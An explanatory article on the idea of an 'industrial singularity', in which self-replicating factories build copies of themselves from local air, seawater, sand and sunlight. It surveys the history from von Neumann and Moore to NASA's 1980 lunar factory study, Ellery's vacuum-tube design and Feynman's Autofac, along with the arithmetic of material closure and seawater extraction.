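# Industrial singularity: self-replicating factories that need no external inputs

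## What is an industrial singularity, and where does the idea come from?

An industrial singularity is a hypothetical runaway growth of production in which factories build more factories, which build more in turn, without supplies or labour from outside. The machines only have to multiply and could be no cleverer than the engineers who designed them, whereas most writing about a technological "singularity" concerns machines that become more intelligent than people. Mathematicians and physicists worked out most of the idea between 1948 and 1979. Discussion of it has revived since 2025, as progress in AI has made factories without workers seem more plausible.

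A self-replicating factory could stand on a dry coast, with solar panels powering pumps that draw in seawater and fans that draw in air. A chemical works would produce substances such as magnesium, chlorine, hydrogen and nitrogen from the water and air, and excavators would dig beach sand for its silicon. Furnaces and machine tools would turn these materials into sheet, wire, pipe and motors for robots to assemble. Some of the output would leave the site as goods. The rest would become a second factory further along the shore, with its own pumps, panels and robots and a copy of the control software. Once the second factory was running, both would build more factories.

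The factory needs nothing beyond the air, water, ground and sunlight at its site. Anything else would be an external input, including bearings, solvent, fuel, technicians and instructions. Only the seed, the first working set of machines, has to come from the ordinary economy.

How fast factories multiply depends partly on how much of their capacity they devote to making copies. A blog post, *more of a multiplicity than a singularity* (2013), illustrates this. If each factory spends a tenth of its capacity on replication and takes five years to make a copy, one factory becomes four in ten years. If each spends half, a copy takes one year, and ten years yield 1,024 factories. The half of their capacity left for ordinary goods then equals the full capacity of 512 factories, compared with 3.6 in the first case. The calculation assumes that a factory can copy every part of itself and never runs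 short of sites or materials, and nearly all the difficulty lies in meeting those conditions.

### An unsettled label

"Industrial singularity" is not an established term, but the idea behind it is fairly common. John Payne (2014), in *The Singularity*, a short comment on the robotics site Robohub, called self-replicating robotic factories a "much stronger candidate" for a robotic singularity than AI. Economists use related phrases. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, tested whether advances in information technology and AI are about to sharply raise the growth rate of the whole economy, which would not require any factory to copy itself. Robin Hanson, an economist who divides human history into periods of foraging, farming and industry, each with a shorter doubling time than the last, has written of *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*.

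The word "singularity" is open to objection. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist whose 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* did much to popularise it, held that superhuman intelligence was the essence of a singularity. Without it, he wrote, there would be only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". By that standard, multiplying factories run by software that is competent but not superhuman would not qualify. In *Import AI 480*, his newsletter on AI research, Jack Clark (2026) defines a singularity as a period in which science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results. The factories would not clearly meet this definition either, because a thousand copies of a known factory present nothing new to understand. The label fits only in a looser sense, as a self-reinforcing change so large that the past becomes a poor guide to what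 follows.

The nearest term in current research is "industrial explosion". Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough note, uses it for a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. In the note's three stages, AI systems first direct human workers, then robots replace those workers, and eventually very small machines take over production. Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) applies the term to a fully automated economy, without assuming superintelligence or any new science. By October 2026 the phrase had reached general commentary, with Daily Baltic's *Robots could build the factories that sideline human workers* (2026) reporting that an Estonian radio commentator had explained it to his audience.

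In this usage, an industrial explosion is the growth of a whole economy, not of a single factory. Binder's calculation covers 402 American industries that buy from one another, so a machine-tool maker can get its steel from one supplier and its electricity from another. The system as a whole needs no human labour, but almost every plant in it depends on deliveries from the others. Forethought likewise expects that single robots will probably not be able to replicate themselves, but that an array of machines spread across a set of factories will do so collectively. The coastal factory has to do all of this production on one site.

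People disagree about how much harder this is. *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, an essay proposing a small automated workshop called an Autofac, starts from the premise that the smallest technological system able to reproduce itself physically is the entire economy. The Autofac would therefore take inputs from that economy. If the premise is right, a self-contained factory would have to either be a miniature economy or use very different technology from today's. Evidence that an automated economy could double quickly does not show that one site could do the same, because the site would need almost complete closure, the engineering term for the share of its own needs that a system can meet.

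Both ideas differ from the intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems at an increasing pace. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, its successor could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

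Each round of Good's loop produces a better designer, whereas each round of the industrial loop produces more equipment, and the design can stay the same. The industrial loop also has to build physical machines, which takes longer than copying software. Forethought points out that a developer can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as training ends, while even a perfect humanoid robot would take years to reach production in the millions. The two loops could still reinforce each other, since more factories would mean more chips and electricity for AI.

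There is little research on the physical side. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) criticizes forecasters for thinking a lot about how capable AI might become but very little about how hard particular technologies would be to build. Epoch AI wants engineering estimates that start from explicit assumptions about AI, but could name only one public example, Binder's work on solar power. The older literature on self-replicating machines therefore still matters.

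### Von Neumann's stock room

The literature on self-replicating machines begins with a problem in logic. A machine tool can cut parts for another machine tool, but a person has to choose the parts and assemble them. It seems that a machine doing the whole job would need a complete plan of itself, which would have to include a plan of the plan, and so on without end.

In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture at the Hixon Symposium in September 1948, John von Neumann explained how a machine could build a copy of itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the standard survey of the field, describes the physical version of his idea. The machine stands in a stockroom full of spare parts and carries a memory tape. Following the instructions on the tape, it collects parts and assembles them into a second machine. It then copies the tape and puts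 the copy into the second machine, which can then do the same.

The machine reads the tape as instructions during construction, then copies it symbol by symbol without interpreting it. The tape therefore doesn't need to contain a description of itself, and the regress disappears. Living cells have a similar arrangement. The physicist Freeman Dyson later compared the tape to DNA and the machinery that acts on it to protein, or in computing terms, to software and hardware.

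The machinery in von Neumann's scheme could also assemble things other than copies of itself if given a different tape. In *From Idea to Reality*, their history of the subject, Taylor and Dorin use the name "maker-replicator" for a self-reproducing machine that is also a general-purpose manufacturing machine, and they find the concept first in von Neumann's work. The coastal factory is a maker-replicator because it has to produce both goods and more factories.

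Von Neumann's scheme showed that self-copying is logically possible, but it did not cover mining, refining or power. His machine would use wires, relays and batteries that somebody else had made, and its descendants would stop multiplying when those parts ran out. For some years, only the specialists who had heard the lectures knew of the scheme. An article by John Kemeny in *Scientific American* brought it to a wider audience in 1955.

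### Moore's artificial living plants

A year later the same magazine published Edward F. Moore's *Artificial Living Plants* (1956), which proposed doing without the stockroom. Moore thought that nobody would ever build von Neumann's machine, because its only use would be as a demonstration. He wanted a machine that would copy itself from natural materials and earn money by doing so. Freitas and Merkle regard this as the first known suggestion of a real-world use for self-replicating machines.

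Moore's machine would work like a botanical plant. It would take raw materials from the air, water and soil, and energy from sunlight, probably through a solar battery or a steam engine. With that energy it would refine the materials and manufacture parts such as wires, solenoids, gears, screws, relays, pipes and tanks. It would then assemble the parts into a duplicate of itself, as von Neumann's machine did.

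He chose the seashore for the first model because of the variety of materials within reach. He expected the air to supply nitrogen, oxygen and argon, and seawater to supply hydrogen, chlorine, sodium, magnesium, sulfur, calcium, potassium, bromine and carbon. The beach would provide silicon and possibly aluminium and iron, so the supply of the metals most familiar from ordinary machinery was uncertain. Other elements would be available in smaller amounts. If the shore model worked, versions for the open ocean and the deserts would follow, and perhaps one for Antarctica.

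Moore ranked the engineering problems by difficulty. He considered the main problem in logic already solved, and thought the rest of the logic was no harder than the routine work of designing computers and telephone exchanges. He thought the electrical and mechanical problems went somewhat beyond those of the automatic factories of his day, but that time and money would solve them. He was most concerned about chemistry and chemical engineering, which he said might need advances over existing technology.

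The designers would therefore start by listing the materials the machine needed, including an electrical conductor, an insulator, a magnetic material, and linings that could withstand molten metal or sulfuric acid. They would then work out a sequence of processes that could make everything on the list. Moore wanted the list as short as possible. He would reuse the same apparatus for different jobs at different stages, and would accept a somewhat inefficient process if it made the machine simpler. Unlike an ordinary manufacturer, which picks the cheapest way to make each product, a self-copying plant must also manufacture the equipment each process requires.

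He proposed choosing between designs by a single measure, the doubling time, which is how long a population of the machines would take to double after allowing for losses from breakdowns, earthquakes and hurricanes. A doubling time of six months or a year would make the machines very successful. A machine that doubled no faster than money earning compound interest (about 14 years at 5 per cent) would be a poor investment.

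Moore agreed with the commercial objection that an ordinary automatic factory would be a much simpler way to make any given product. But such a factory produces goods at a constant rate, while a population of self-replicating machines that doubles every T years grows by a factor of 2^(t/T) in t years. With a doubling time of one year, a single machine becomes 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, in 30 years. With a doubling time of six months, the same growth takes 15 years. Moore added that nobody could let this growth continue indefinitely, since the machines would soon fill the oceans and the continents, and he foresaw a need for international controls. The machines would also need wheels or propellers to move out of one another's way, because they would block one another's sunlight if they stayed crowded together.

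The choice of product also mattered. If the machine used magnesium as its main structural material, its owners could harvest the machines themselves for the metal, much as people cut mahogany. The machine could also produce a material it didn't need itself. Moore gave the example of extracting gold from seawater but warned against it, because an exponentially growing supply would soon destroy the scarcity that gives gold most of its value, and gold meets no essential human need. Fresh water was a much better candidate, because many parts of the world need it in great quantities. The same warning applies to any product of a self-copying industry, since today's price is a poor guide to what the product will be worth once a billion machines are making it.

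He gave two estimates of the cost, which he admitted were guesses. If existing chemistry offered a short list of materials that simple, efficient processes could make, the design might take five or ten years and as little as $50 million to $75 million in 1956 dollars. If the machine needed new processes and a long list of materials, each obtained at low yield, the work could cost hundreds of millions and take decades. Seventy years later, no such machine exists. This fits the second estimate better than the first, but it is weak evidence because nobody seems to have funded an attempt on the scale he had in mind.

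Science fiction explored a similar idea at about the same time. Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" (November 1955) describes a nationwide network of automatic factories that produce food, consumer goods and miniature replicas of factories. At the end of the story, a factory close to destruction shoots out metal seeds that grow into new factories. Freitas and Merkle relay a claim that Dick had finished the story by October 1954, before either *Scientific American* article. They trace Poul Anderson's "Epilogue" (1962) more directly to Moore, since its self-replicating factory barges use minerals from the sea.

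### Dyson's egg machines, and his doubts

In a 1970 lecture, Dyson described thought experiments about self-replicating machines, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce at length. One involves a desert machine that builds itself mainly from the silicon and aluminium in ordinary rock, draws the little moisture it needs from the air, and produces both electricity and the lines to deliver it. The descendants of one machine could generate a hundred times the power output of the United States in 1970.

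Dyson wanted such a machine for economic reasons. He argued that sunlight was abundant and clean, and that people made little use of it only because the equipment cost too much. A machine that builds copies of itself seems to avoid that cost, since the buyer pays only for the prototype and the land. There would be further expense if land were scarce or the machines needed maintenance they could not do themselves. Even so, self-replication would change the price of capital equipment more than the price of any one product.

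Dyson also imagined an "industrial development kit" for poorer countries. For a small down payment, a government would buy an "egg machine" that grew within a few years into a complete system of basic industries, with transport and communications. The vendor's guarantee would hold only if the buyer kept people out of the construction area while the system grew. The kit is closer to a small industrial explosion than to Moore's single plant, because it produces a set of industries that supply one another. In 1979 Dyson proposed a variant of Moore's idea, a self-replicating boat that distils fresh water with solar energy, also collects rain, and sails to a pumping station when its tank is full.

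By then he had expressed doubts about using such machines on Earth at all. In a 1972 lecture, *The World, The Flesh, and the Devil*, he predicted that they could bring growth so fast that economic constraints would no longer decide how people live. He assumed without argument that their programs would always remain under human control, but he still thought that unwise use offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". Self-reproducing machines could spread through the oceans and gather minerals, but a society without pressing economic needs might prefer to have corals and oysters do the same job more quietly, even if less efficiently.

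Dyson expected people to restrict the machines for ecological or aesthetic reasons, not because the machines would fail. He thought people could afford to do so because the machines, or biological substitutes for them, would already have made everyone rich. He thought the machines belonged on the Moon, on Mars and among the asteroids, where they could be made of iron, aluminium and silicon and use rock and sunlight without harming any ecology. Some later engineers have also proposed building industry in space. Clark describes a 2016 paper by researchers at NASA's Kennedy Space Center on a lunar industry that would begin with roughly eighteenth-century machinery and advance over a few decades to making its own electronics.

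## What must a factory make for itself to need nothing from outside?

A factory can have closure in some respects and lack it in others. In the summer of 1980 a NASA study group designed a self-copying factory for the Moon. Its report, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (eds. Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), divides closure into matter, energy and information. Matter closure requires the factory to refine every substance it uses and make every component from those substances. Energy closure requires enough power, in the right form, to do the work. Information closure requires the factory to direct all of this itself. A plant that makes its own screws and motors but runs on software in somebody else's data centre lacks information closure.

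A closed factory also has to make enough of every part quickly enough. If its one lathe can cut every gear in the design but would take thirty years to cut the gears for a second factory, the factory cannot usefully copy itself.

Complete closure is logically possible. The NASA team's test was to count how many new parts a design needs, on average, to make each part already in it. The parts list is finite only if that average is below one, and even then it may be very long. A design that starts with 1,000 parts ends up with 10,000 if the average is 0.9, and with 100,000 if it is 0.99.

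### What a small import bill does to growth

Suppose a 100-tonne seed factory makes 99 per cent of the mass it adds as it grows and imports the rest. After 20 doublings it weighs about 105 million tonnes and has used about a million tonnes of imports. If it doubles every year, its suppliers have to deliver one tonne in the first year and 524,000 tonnes, half of the total, in the twentieth.

If they can deliver only 1,000 tonnes a year, growth is unaffected for the first ten years. By then the system weighs about 100,000 tonnes, and the next doubling would use a full year's supply. From then on it can add only 100,000 tonnes a year, so growth changes from exponential to linear. After 20 years it weighs about 1.1 million tonnes, roughly a hundredth of what unrestricted doubling would have produced.

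In general, a system with closure c and a fixed annual supply S cannot add more than S/(1 − c) a year, however many machines it already has. Raising closure from 99 to 99.9 per cent makes this limit ten times higher, so the system reaches it a little over three doublings later. Wear reduces growth further because replacement machines also need imported parts. If machines last 20 years and nobody can reuse their imported parts, replacements eventually take the entire 1,000 tonnes, and the system in the example stops growing at about 2 million tonnes.

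A fixed stock of imports restricts a self-replicating factory more than a fixed flow does, because replication ends when the stock runs out. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) describes a spacecraft of less than 100 kilograms that would make its own mechanical parts in space but carry several sets of electronics from Earth for its copies.

### Why the last parts are the hardest

Measuring closure by mass overstates a factory's self-sufficiency, because many of the parts that are hardest to make weigh very little. Freitas and Zachary (1981) cite studies of space manufacturing which estimated that plants not meant to copy themselves could reach 90 to 96 per cent closure. The remainder consisted of "vitamin parts" such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

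Chips are the extreme case. According to Alex Ellery's *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016), a modern chip foundry costs around $10 billion and uses about 30 different physical and chemical processes. A self-copying factory would have to reproduce all that equipment to make a few kilograms of chips. The Kennedy Space Center plan for a lunar industry, *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016), calls nearly full closure "vastly easier" than full closure because chip-making equipment is heavy and building it would take up much of the industry's capacity in every round of copying.

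Less exotic parts also require long chains of materials and equipment. A ball bearing is mostly steel, but its balls must be hard and very nearly round, so the factory needs grinding machines, abrasives and accurate gauges. To make silicone oil, Ellery's lunar lubricant, methane and steam first react over a nickel catalyst to give carbon monoxide and hydrogen. An alumina catalyst helps turn these into methanol, which hydrochloric acid converts into chloromethane. The chloromethane reacts with silicon over a copper catalyst, and water turns the product into silicone. The process regenerates the acid, but the factory still needs a stock of it, the three catalysts, and vessels that can withstand the heat and pressure. Sensors need further materials. Ellery would use selenium to detect light, and expects to find it mainly in metallic meteorites.

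Rare elements cause a similar problem in mining. The NASA team calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory must process to get enough of each element for one kilogram of new machinery:

R = O / (E × I)

Here O is the element's share of the finished machine, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team assumed to be 0.93. Iron makes up 13.2 per cent of the soil in the lunar maria, the dark plains, so a machine that is half iron needs about 4 kilograms of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up only about 14 parts per million, so if one thousandth of the same machine is copper, it needs 75 kilograms of soil per kilogram. A plant can extract several elements in turn from the same soil, so the element that needs the most soil determines how much the plant has to dig.

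The team applied this to three lists of materials. A mix of 84 elements, based on American industry, needed 2,984 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product. A shorter list of 28 elements needed 1,631 kilograms, and the 18 elements chosen for the lunar factory needed 45. In all three cases, 2 to 14 kilograms of soil were enough for 90 per cent closure, but getting the rest meant processing ten to a thousand times as much soil. The team estimated that a lunar factory able to produce all 84 elements would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself.

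### NASA's lunar factory

The team's factory would begin as a 100-tonne seed, roughly the combined lunar payload of four Apollo missions. They chose that figure partly because of launch capacity and partly because some equipment works badly below a certain size. The factory's chemical plant, for example, could not practically weigh less than about a tonne.

After landing, robots would level the ground and use focused sunlight to melt the soil into a floor of basalt slabs. They would set up a circular factory 120 metres across on this floor, under a canopy of solar cells. Mining robots resembling front loaders would dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory, bring in the soil and return the waste to the pit. The chemical plant would use hydrofluoric acid to separate the soil into metals, silicon and other materials, and other machines would turn these into parts and assemble them. Unpacking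 would take a year. The estimated masses were as follows.

| Subsystem | Mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Navigation beacons | 1.0 |
| Paving robots | 12.0 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Parts fabrication | 0.1–20.4 |
| Assembly robots, warehouse and transport | 2.1–3.2 |
| Mobile assembly and repair robots | 4.0 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Solar canopy | 22.0 |
| Total | 63–146 |

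Power estimates ranged even more widely, from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, with a nominal value of 1.7. The lower mass total excludes the chip plant, which the team estimated at 3 tonnes in one passage and 7 in another. Both figures seem very low compared with Ellery's description of a modern foundry, although the lunar plant would have made much simpler chips.

The factory's replication time of one year was an assumption, though people often quote it as a finding. The team chose it before estimating what equipment could make 100 tonnes of machinery a year. At that rate, simple doubling would bring output to about 51,000 tonnes a year by the tenth working year. If all the machines worked together on each new copy, so that new equipment started work sooner, output would reach about 1.2 million tonnes a year.

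The team's argument that the factory could supply itself was strongest for materials. It listed the substances the factory needed, added whatever was necessary to produce them, and repeated this until the list stopped growing. The final list had 18 elements, 12 minerals or mineral types and 11 other process chemicals. The team could not specify how to extract boron, an ingredient of the solar cells and chips, because too little was known about where it occurs on the Moon. It also did not work out how much of each substance every machine would contain, so it could not prove that the quantities balanced.

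The case for parts was weaker. Proving parts closure would have required listing every screw, spring and washer and showing that the factory could make them all within a year. The team thought this would take tens of thousands of hours and did not attempt it. It argued instead that machines of all kinds consist largely of the same components, such as bolts, shafts, wire and tubes, and that plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining could produce most of them. This makes parts closure plausible, but a single forgotten component can stop a real factory. Ellery points out that the laser would be hard for a self-copying system to build.

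Freitas and Merkle explain that the designers wanted the factory to supply all its own materials, parts and energy, but not necessarily its own information, so people on Earth could have run it remotely. A full description of the factory would have taken 272 billion bits of memory, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card. The plans are now easy to store, but carrying them out without help remains an obstacle.

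The team concluded that full closure was possible in principle, but that importing 5 to 10 per cent might be more economical. It also acknowledged that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

### Ellery's way around the chip plant

Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Ottawa, thinks a self-replicating machine needs nearly 100 per cent closure and should reach it by using fewer kinds of material, part and process. He rules out a chip foundry as "totally infeasible" for such a system. He would replace transistors with vacuum tubes, which a factory can make from nickel, tungsten and glass or ceramic. Vacuum-tube technology would also replace solar cells. Mirrors or lenses would concentrate sunlight on a metal surface until it gave off electrons, converting about 10 per cent of the heat into electricity. Flywheels would store energy for the two-week lunar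 night.

The other basic component is the electric motor. Lathes, drills, pumps, excavators and 3D printers are largely arrangements of motors, so Ellery argues that a system able to print a complete motor, with its controls and sensors, could print almost any machine. The printer would make a small circuit of artificial neurons for each task instead of a general-purpose computer.

Most of the structure would be iron, which the factory would extract from the lunar mineral ilmenite and make into alloys. Nickel, cobalt, tungsten and selenium would have to come from the remains of asteroids that struck the Moon. Sodium and chlorine would still come from Earth. The factory would recycle them, but new copies would need more. Ellery welcomes this "salt contingency" as a way to prevent uncontrolled replication.

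His group had built only fragments of this system when the paper appeared:

- A motor with 3D-printed plastic parts, driven by wires that contract when heated, suffered from too much friction. A version in aluminium and steel turned, but only about once a second.
- A more conventional motor with a hand-wound core worked far better. The group had also printed the steel layers of a core, but as a single piece, which would let wasteful currents flow between them.
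- An electronic circuit of two artificial neurons steered a small desktop robot around obstacles. The group had not yet printed such a circuit.

These experiments support parts of the design, but none has produced a printed motor system, let alone a machine that copies one. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), which builds on the lunar scheme, argues that adding asteroid material permits full physical closure. That claim covers which materials are available, not whether anyone can make all the machines work together. The paper also argues for nuclear fission with lunar fuel over solar power, because a reactor can run through the night.

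A factory can make vacuum tubes without a chip plant, but tubes provide far less computing power than chips. The wartime Colossus computer had 2,400 tubes, while a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors. Ellery's simple circuits may be enough for routine movements in a carefully arranged workplace. If the factory needs modern AI to handle breakdowns and surprises, it must either make chips itself or rely on someone who does.

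### The Autofac and the whole economy

Carl Feynman's Autofac is designed to use imported supplies. It is a metal box about a metre on each side, weighing about 50 kilograms and filled with robot arms and small machine tools. An AI system in a distant data centre would run it, with human help when necessary. To make a copy, it would use 60 kilograms of castings, electronics and other supplies and about 3 kilowatts of electricity. Feynman estimates copying would take five weeks, partly because smaller machine tools can finish their work faster.

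By weight, the inputs would be 92 per cent steel, 6 per cent lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2 per cent everything else, including copper wire, insulation, grinding wheels and electronics. Feynman got these proportions by scaling down the American economy, not from a parts list for a finished design. Later Autofacs would build wind turbines and a steel mill, leaving only a "starter pack" of about one kilogram to buy for each new machine. He imagines a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic after three years. Their starter packs, which include the electronics, would total a million tonnes, about the same as the imports of the 99-per-cent-closed seed.

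Making one more input internally can force the whole system to grow, as with steel. A small batch of molten steel loses heat too quickly, and Feynman guesses that the smallest sensible batch is about a cubic metre. A mill making five such batches a day could supply 15,000 Autofacs. An Autofac fits in a garden shed, but it would take thousands of them to justify producing their own steel.

This is relevant to his remark that the smallest technological system capable of reproducing itself is the entire economy. The economy is the only example anyone has seen, but much of what it produces has nothing to do with making machines. A factory staffed by robots does not need food, clothes, pianos or hospitals. It could use one design of pump instead of the thousands on the market, and Feynman thinks four sizes of machine screw would be enough for the Autofac. NASA's reduction from 84 elements to 18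 shows how much a designer can remove from the list of materials alone.

But each simplification has a drawback. Machine shops mostly cut metal with carbide tools, which a simpler factory could replace with hardened steel. It could soften a worn steel tool, recut it and harden it again. But steel tools cut more slowly, and the best kinds contain tungsten or other uncommon metals. A factory that makes many such substitutions may need fewer products but take much longer to copy itself.

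The list could be much shorter than today's, judging by the industry of 1850, which built steam engines and machine tools from ore and coal without any electronics. But that industry relied on people to see what was happening, handle the parts and decide what to do next. Replacing them adds cameras, motors and chips to the list, along with everything needed to make them. The minimum therefore depends heavily on how simple a robot's control system can be, which is the least tested part of Ellery's design.

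The NASA report also relays an argument that existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of parts, so a finite set of machines can make them all. But a factory that makes tens of thousands of products, each with a minimum scale of production, could still be as large as a national industry. Feynman's remark probably overstates the minimum size, but neither Ellery nor the NASA team has shown that the minimum is anywhere near the size of a single plant.

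### When to buy and when to make

Ordinary firms have little reason to seek closure. A pump maker may need a few tonnes of bearings a year, so its own bearing line would stand idle most of the time. A bearing factory can serve thousands of customers and keep its machines busy all day. Idle equipment is a bigger problem in a self-copying factory, because every copy has to include it.

Suppose that making the last 1 per cent of a 100-tonne factory would require another 50 tonnes of equipment. Each self-sufficient factory would then weigh 150 tonnes, and the number of factories would double every 18 months instead of every year. Buying the last parts is clearly better at this stage, because one factory would become 1,024 after ten years, compared with only about 100 if the factories made everything themselves.

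But if outside supply is fixed at 1,000 tonnes a year, the first design can add at most 1,000 factories a year, while the second, self-sufficient design keeps doubling. The second overtakes the first just after year 20, and by year 30 it has about a million factories against 21,000. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that a growing system should buy the parts that are hardest to make while they are plentiful, and start making them before outside supply limits its growth.

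The Kennedy Space Center plan follows a similar path, starting with an industry that cannot copy itself. It might never make an exact copy, because even after reaching full closure, each generation could build something more advanced than itself.

Distance can make self-sufficiency worthwhile much earlier. Ellery assumes that landing a kilogram on the Moon costs $2 million. At that price, importing 1 per cent of each new factory would add $20,000 per kilogram to its cost. If a fully closed one-tonne seed made a million copies of itself, the cost of launching the seed would come to only $2 per kilogram of factory. On Earth, where shipping a chip costs very little, saving on transport is rarely reason enough to eliminate the same 1 per cent. Stronger reasons would be an embargo, a war, or suppliers that cannot expand as quickly as the factories.

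### What existing machines still need

As of late 2026, nobody has built a factory that copies itself from raw materials. Several systems do part of this, and the best known is a plant that the Japanese company Fujitsu Fanuc opened near Lake Yamanaka in January 1981. According to Freitas and Merkle, its robots made other robots, and nobody was present for one or two of its three daily shifts. It still had a planned staff of about 100 supervisors. The plant failed commercially and closed. In 1998 Fanuc opened a new version, in which a two-armed robot used a camera and force sensors to assemble smaller robots. The robots could build more robots only if somebody supplied the parts.

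Other factories run with few or no people but don't make copies of themselves. By 2004 IBM had a keyboard factory in Texas where no one touched the product. Engineers and technicians looked after the machines, and lorry drivers delivered the materials. Such automation provides some information closure during normal operation. People still design each automated process, and at that time they also did most of the wiring and sensor installation in electromechanical products.

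A company called SciNet designed a $3.2 million assembly plant that could make more than 700 kinds of small factory in shipping containers, including factories for machine tools, ball bearings and electrical generators. Freitas and Merkle think it plausible that these factories could together produce a second assembly plant, but found no evidence either way. The plant would also have needed human operators.

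In 1995 Raj Reddy, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, listed "95% self-replicating systems" among the goals technology could reach within twenty years. Ellery's paper appeared just after that deadline, and its main existing example was RepRap, a 3D printer that prints its own plastic parts. A RepRap cannot make its metal rods, motors, sensors or electronics. Its owner has to buy those parts and the raw plastic, provide the electricity and assemble the new printer.

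## Can factories be built from air and seawater alone?

A self-contained factory may dig up the ground it stands on, and Moore's would have used the beach. Using only air and seawater is a stricter requirement, but both have nearly the same composition everywhere, so a factory that needed nothing else could keep replicating without having to find ore. *The Ocean is Teeming with Critical Minerals* (2026), an article from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, similarly says that a design for extraction equipment that works on one shore should work on most others.

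Air and seawater contain very little of the metals that machines are usually made of. The seawater concentrations below come from *Dissolved Chemicals in Seawater*, a chapter of an open LibreTexts textbook. The hydrogen and oxygen values are for the water itself. The last column assumes that a plant recovers every atom.

| Supply | Element | Seawater (mg per kg) | Air (by volume) | Seawater per tonne of element (tonnes) |
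|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | Oxygen | 858,000 | 21% | 1.2 |
| Plentiful | Hydrogen | 108,000 | trace | 9 |
| Plentiful | Chlorine | 19,360 | – | 52 |
| Plentiful | Sodium | 10,780 | – | 93 |
| Plentiful | Magnesium | 1,280 | – | 780 |
| Plentiful | Sulfur | 898 | trace | 1,100 |
| Plentiful | Calcium | 412 | – | 2,400 |
| Plentiful | Potassium | 399 | – | 2,500 |
| Plentiful | Carbon | 27 | 0.04%, as carbon dioxide | 37,000 |
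| Plentiful | Nitrogen | 8.3 | 78% | 120,000 |
| Usable | Bromine | 67 | – | 15,000 |
| Usable | Boron | 4.5 | – | 220,000 |
| Usable | Silicon | 2.8 | – | 360,000 |
| Usable | Fluorine | 1.3 | – | 770,000 |
| Usable | Lithium | 0.18 | – | 5.6 million |
| Nearly absent | Nickel | 0.00048 | – | 2.1 billion |
| Nearly absent | Copper | 0.00015 | – | 6.7 billion |
| Nearly absent | Iron | 0.00003 | – | 33 billion |
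| Nearly absent | Aluminium | 0.00003 | – | 33 billion |

Iron and aluminium are among the most common elements in rock, but seawater contains little of either because they form hydroxides that hardly dissolve, and sinking particles carry away much of what does. At the concentration in the table, the oceans hold about 40 million tonnes of dissolved iron, roughly as much as the world's steelworks produce in a week.

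The figures for the rarest metals are uncertain. According to LibreTexts, metal from the sampling bottle or laboratory dust can exceed the amount in the water, which is probably why many older values are too high. *Extracting Minerals from Seawater* (Bardi, 2010), which analyzes the energy such extraction would need, used 0.9 micrograms of copper per kilogram, six times the value in the table. The calculations below use 0.2 micrograms, a round figure in line with modern measurements. Silicon concentrations vary because marine organisms use the element, so surface water may contain much less than the average.

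### The elements that are easy to get

About 780 tonnes of seawater, a third of an Olympic swimming pool, contain a tonne of magnesium. Extracting it is already proven on an industrial scale. The Dow Chemical Company poured the first ingot of seawater magnesium at Freeport, Texas, on 21 January 1941, according to Dow's *Mining the “Blue Economy”*. Later that year, Time's *Revolution in Magnesium* reported that the $15 million plant would soon take in 12 million gallons of seawater a day and produce 50 tons (45 tonnes) of metal. That much seawater contains about 60 tonnes of magnesium, so Dow expected to recover roughly three quarters of it.

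The plant's capacity eventually reached 65,000 tonnes a year. It closed in November 1998 after a lightning strike and two months of flooding, although magnesium had not become any harder to extract from seawater. Kramer's *Magnesium*, the US Geological Survey's review of that year, reports that Dow had already been trying to sell the business for about a year, and that American magnesium imports were the highest on record.

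Dow's process first mixed lime with seawater, which turned the dissolved magnesium into solid magnesium hydroxide. Hydrochloric acid converted the hydroxide into magnesium chloride. After the chloride was dried and melted, an electric current split it into magnesium and chlorine gas. A closed factory could remake the acid by combining that chlorine with hydrogen. It could replace the lime with sodium hydroxide made by passing a current through brine. PNNL has developed a reactor in which seawater and sodium hydroxide flow side by side and magnesium hydroxide forms where they meet.

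An improvement for ordinary industry can be a step backwards for a self-copying one. The American Chemical Society's *Extracting magnesium salt from seawater with electricity* (2026) describes a newer method that uses bismuth electrodes to collect magnesium from real seawater without added chemicals. The inventors estimate a cost of about $107 per ton of magnesium chloride, before drying. But bismuth is about 5,000 times scarcer in seawater than copper, so a factory that gets its materials from seawater could not make the electrodes for its copies.

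A plant at Kure Beach, North Carolina, also extracted bromine from seawater, from 1934 to 1945, for use in a petrol additive. The North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources (2016) reports that the plant cost $3 million and produced up to 15,000 pounds a day, using 2,000 gallons of seawater per pound. Seawater contains only about a twentieth as much bromine as magnesium, but based on the concentration in the table, the plant recovered nearly 90 per cent of it.

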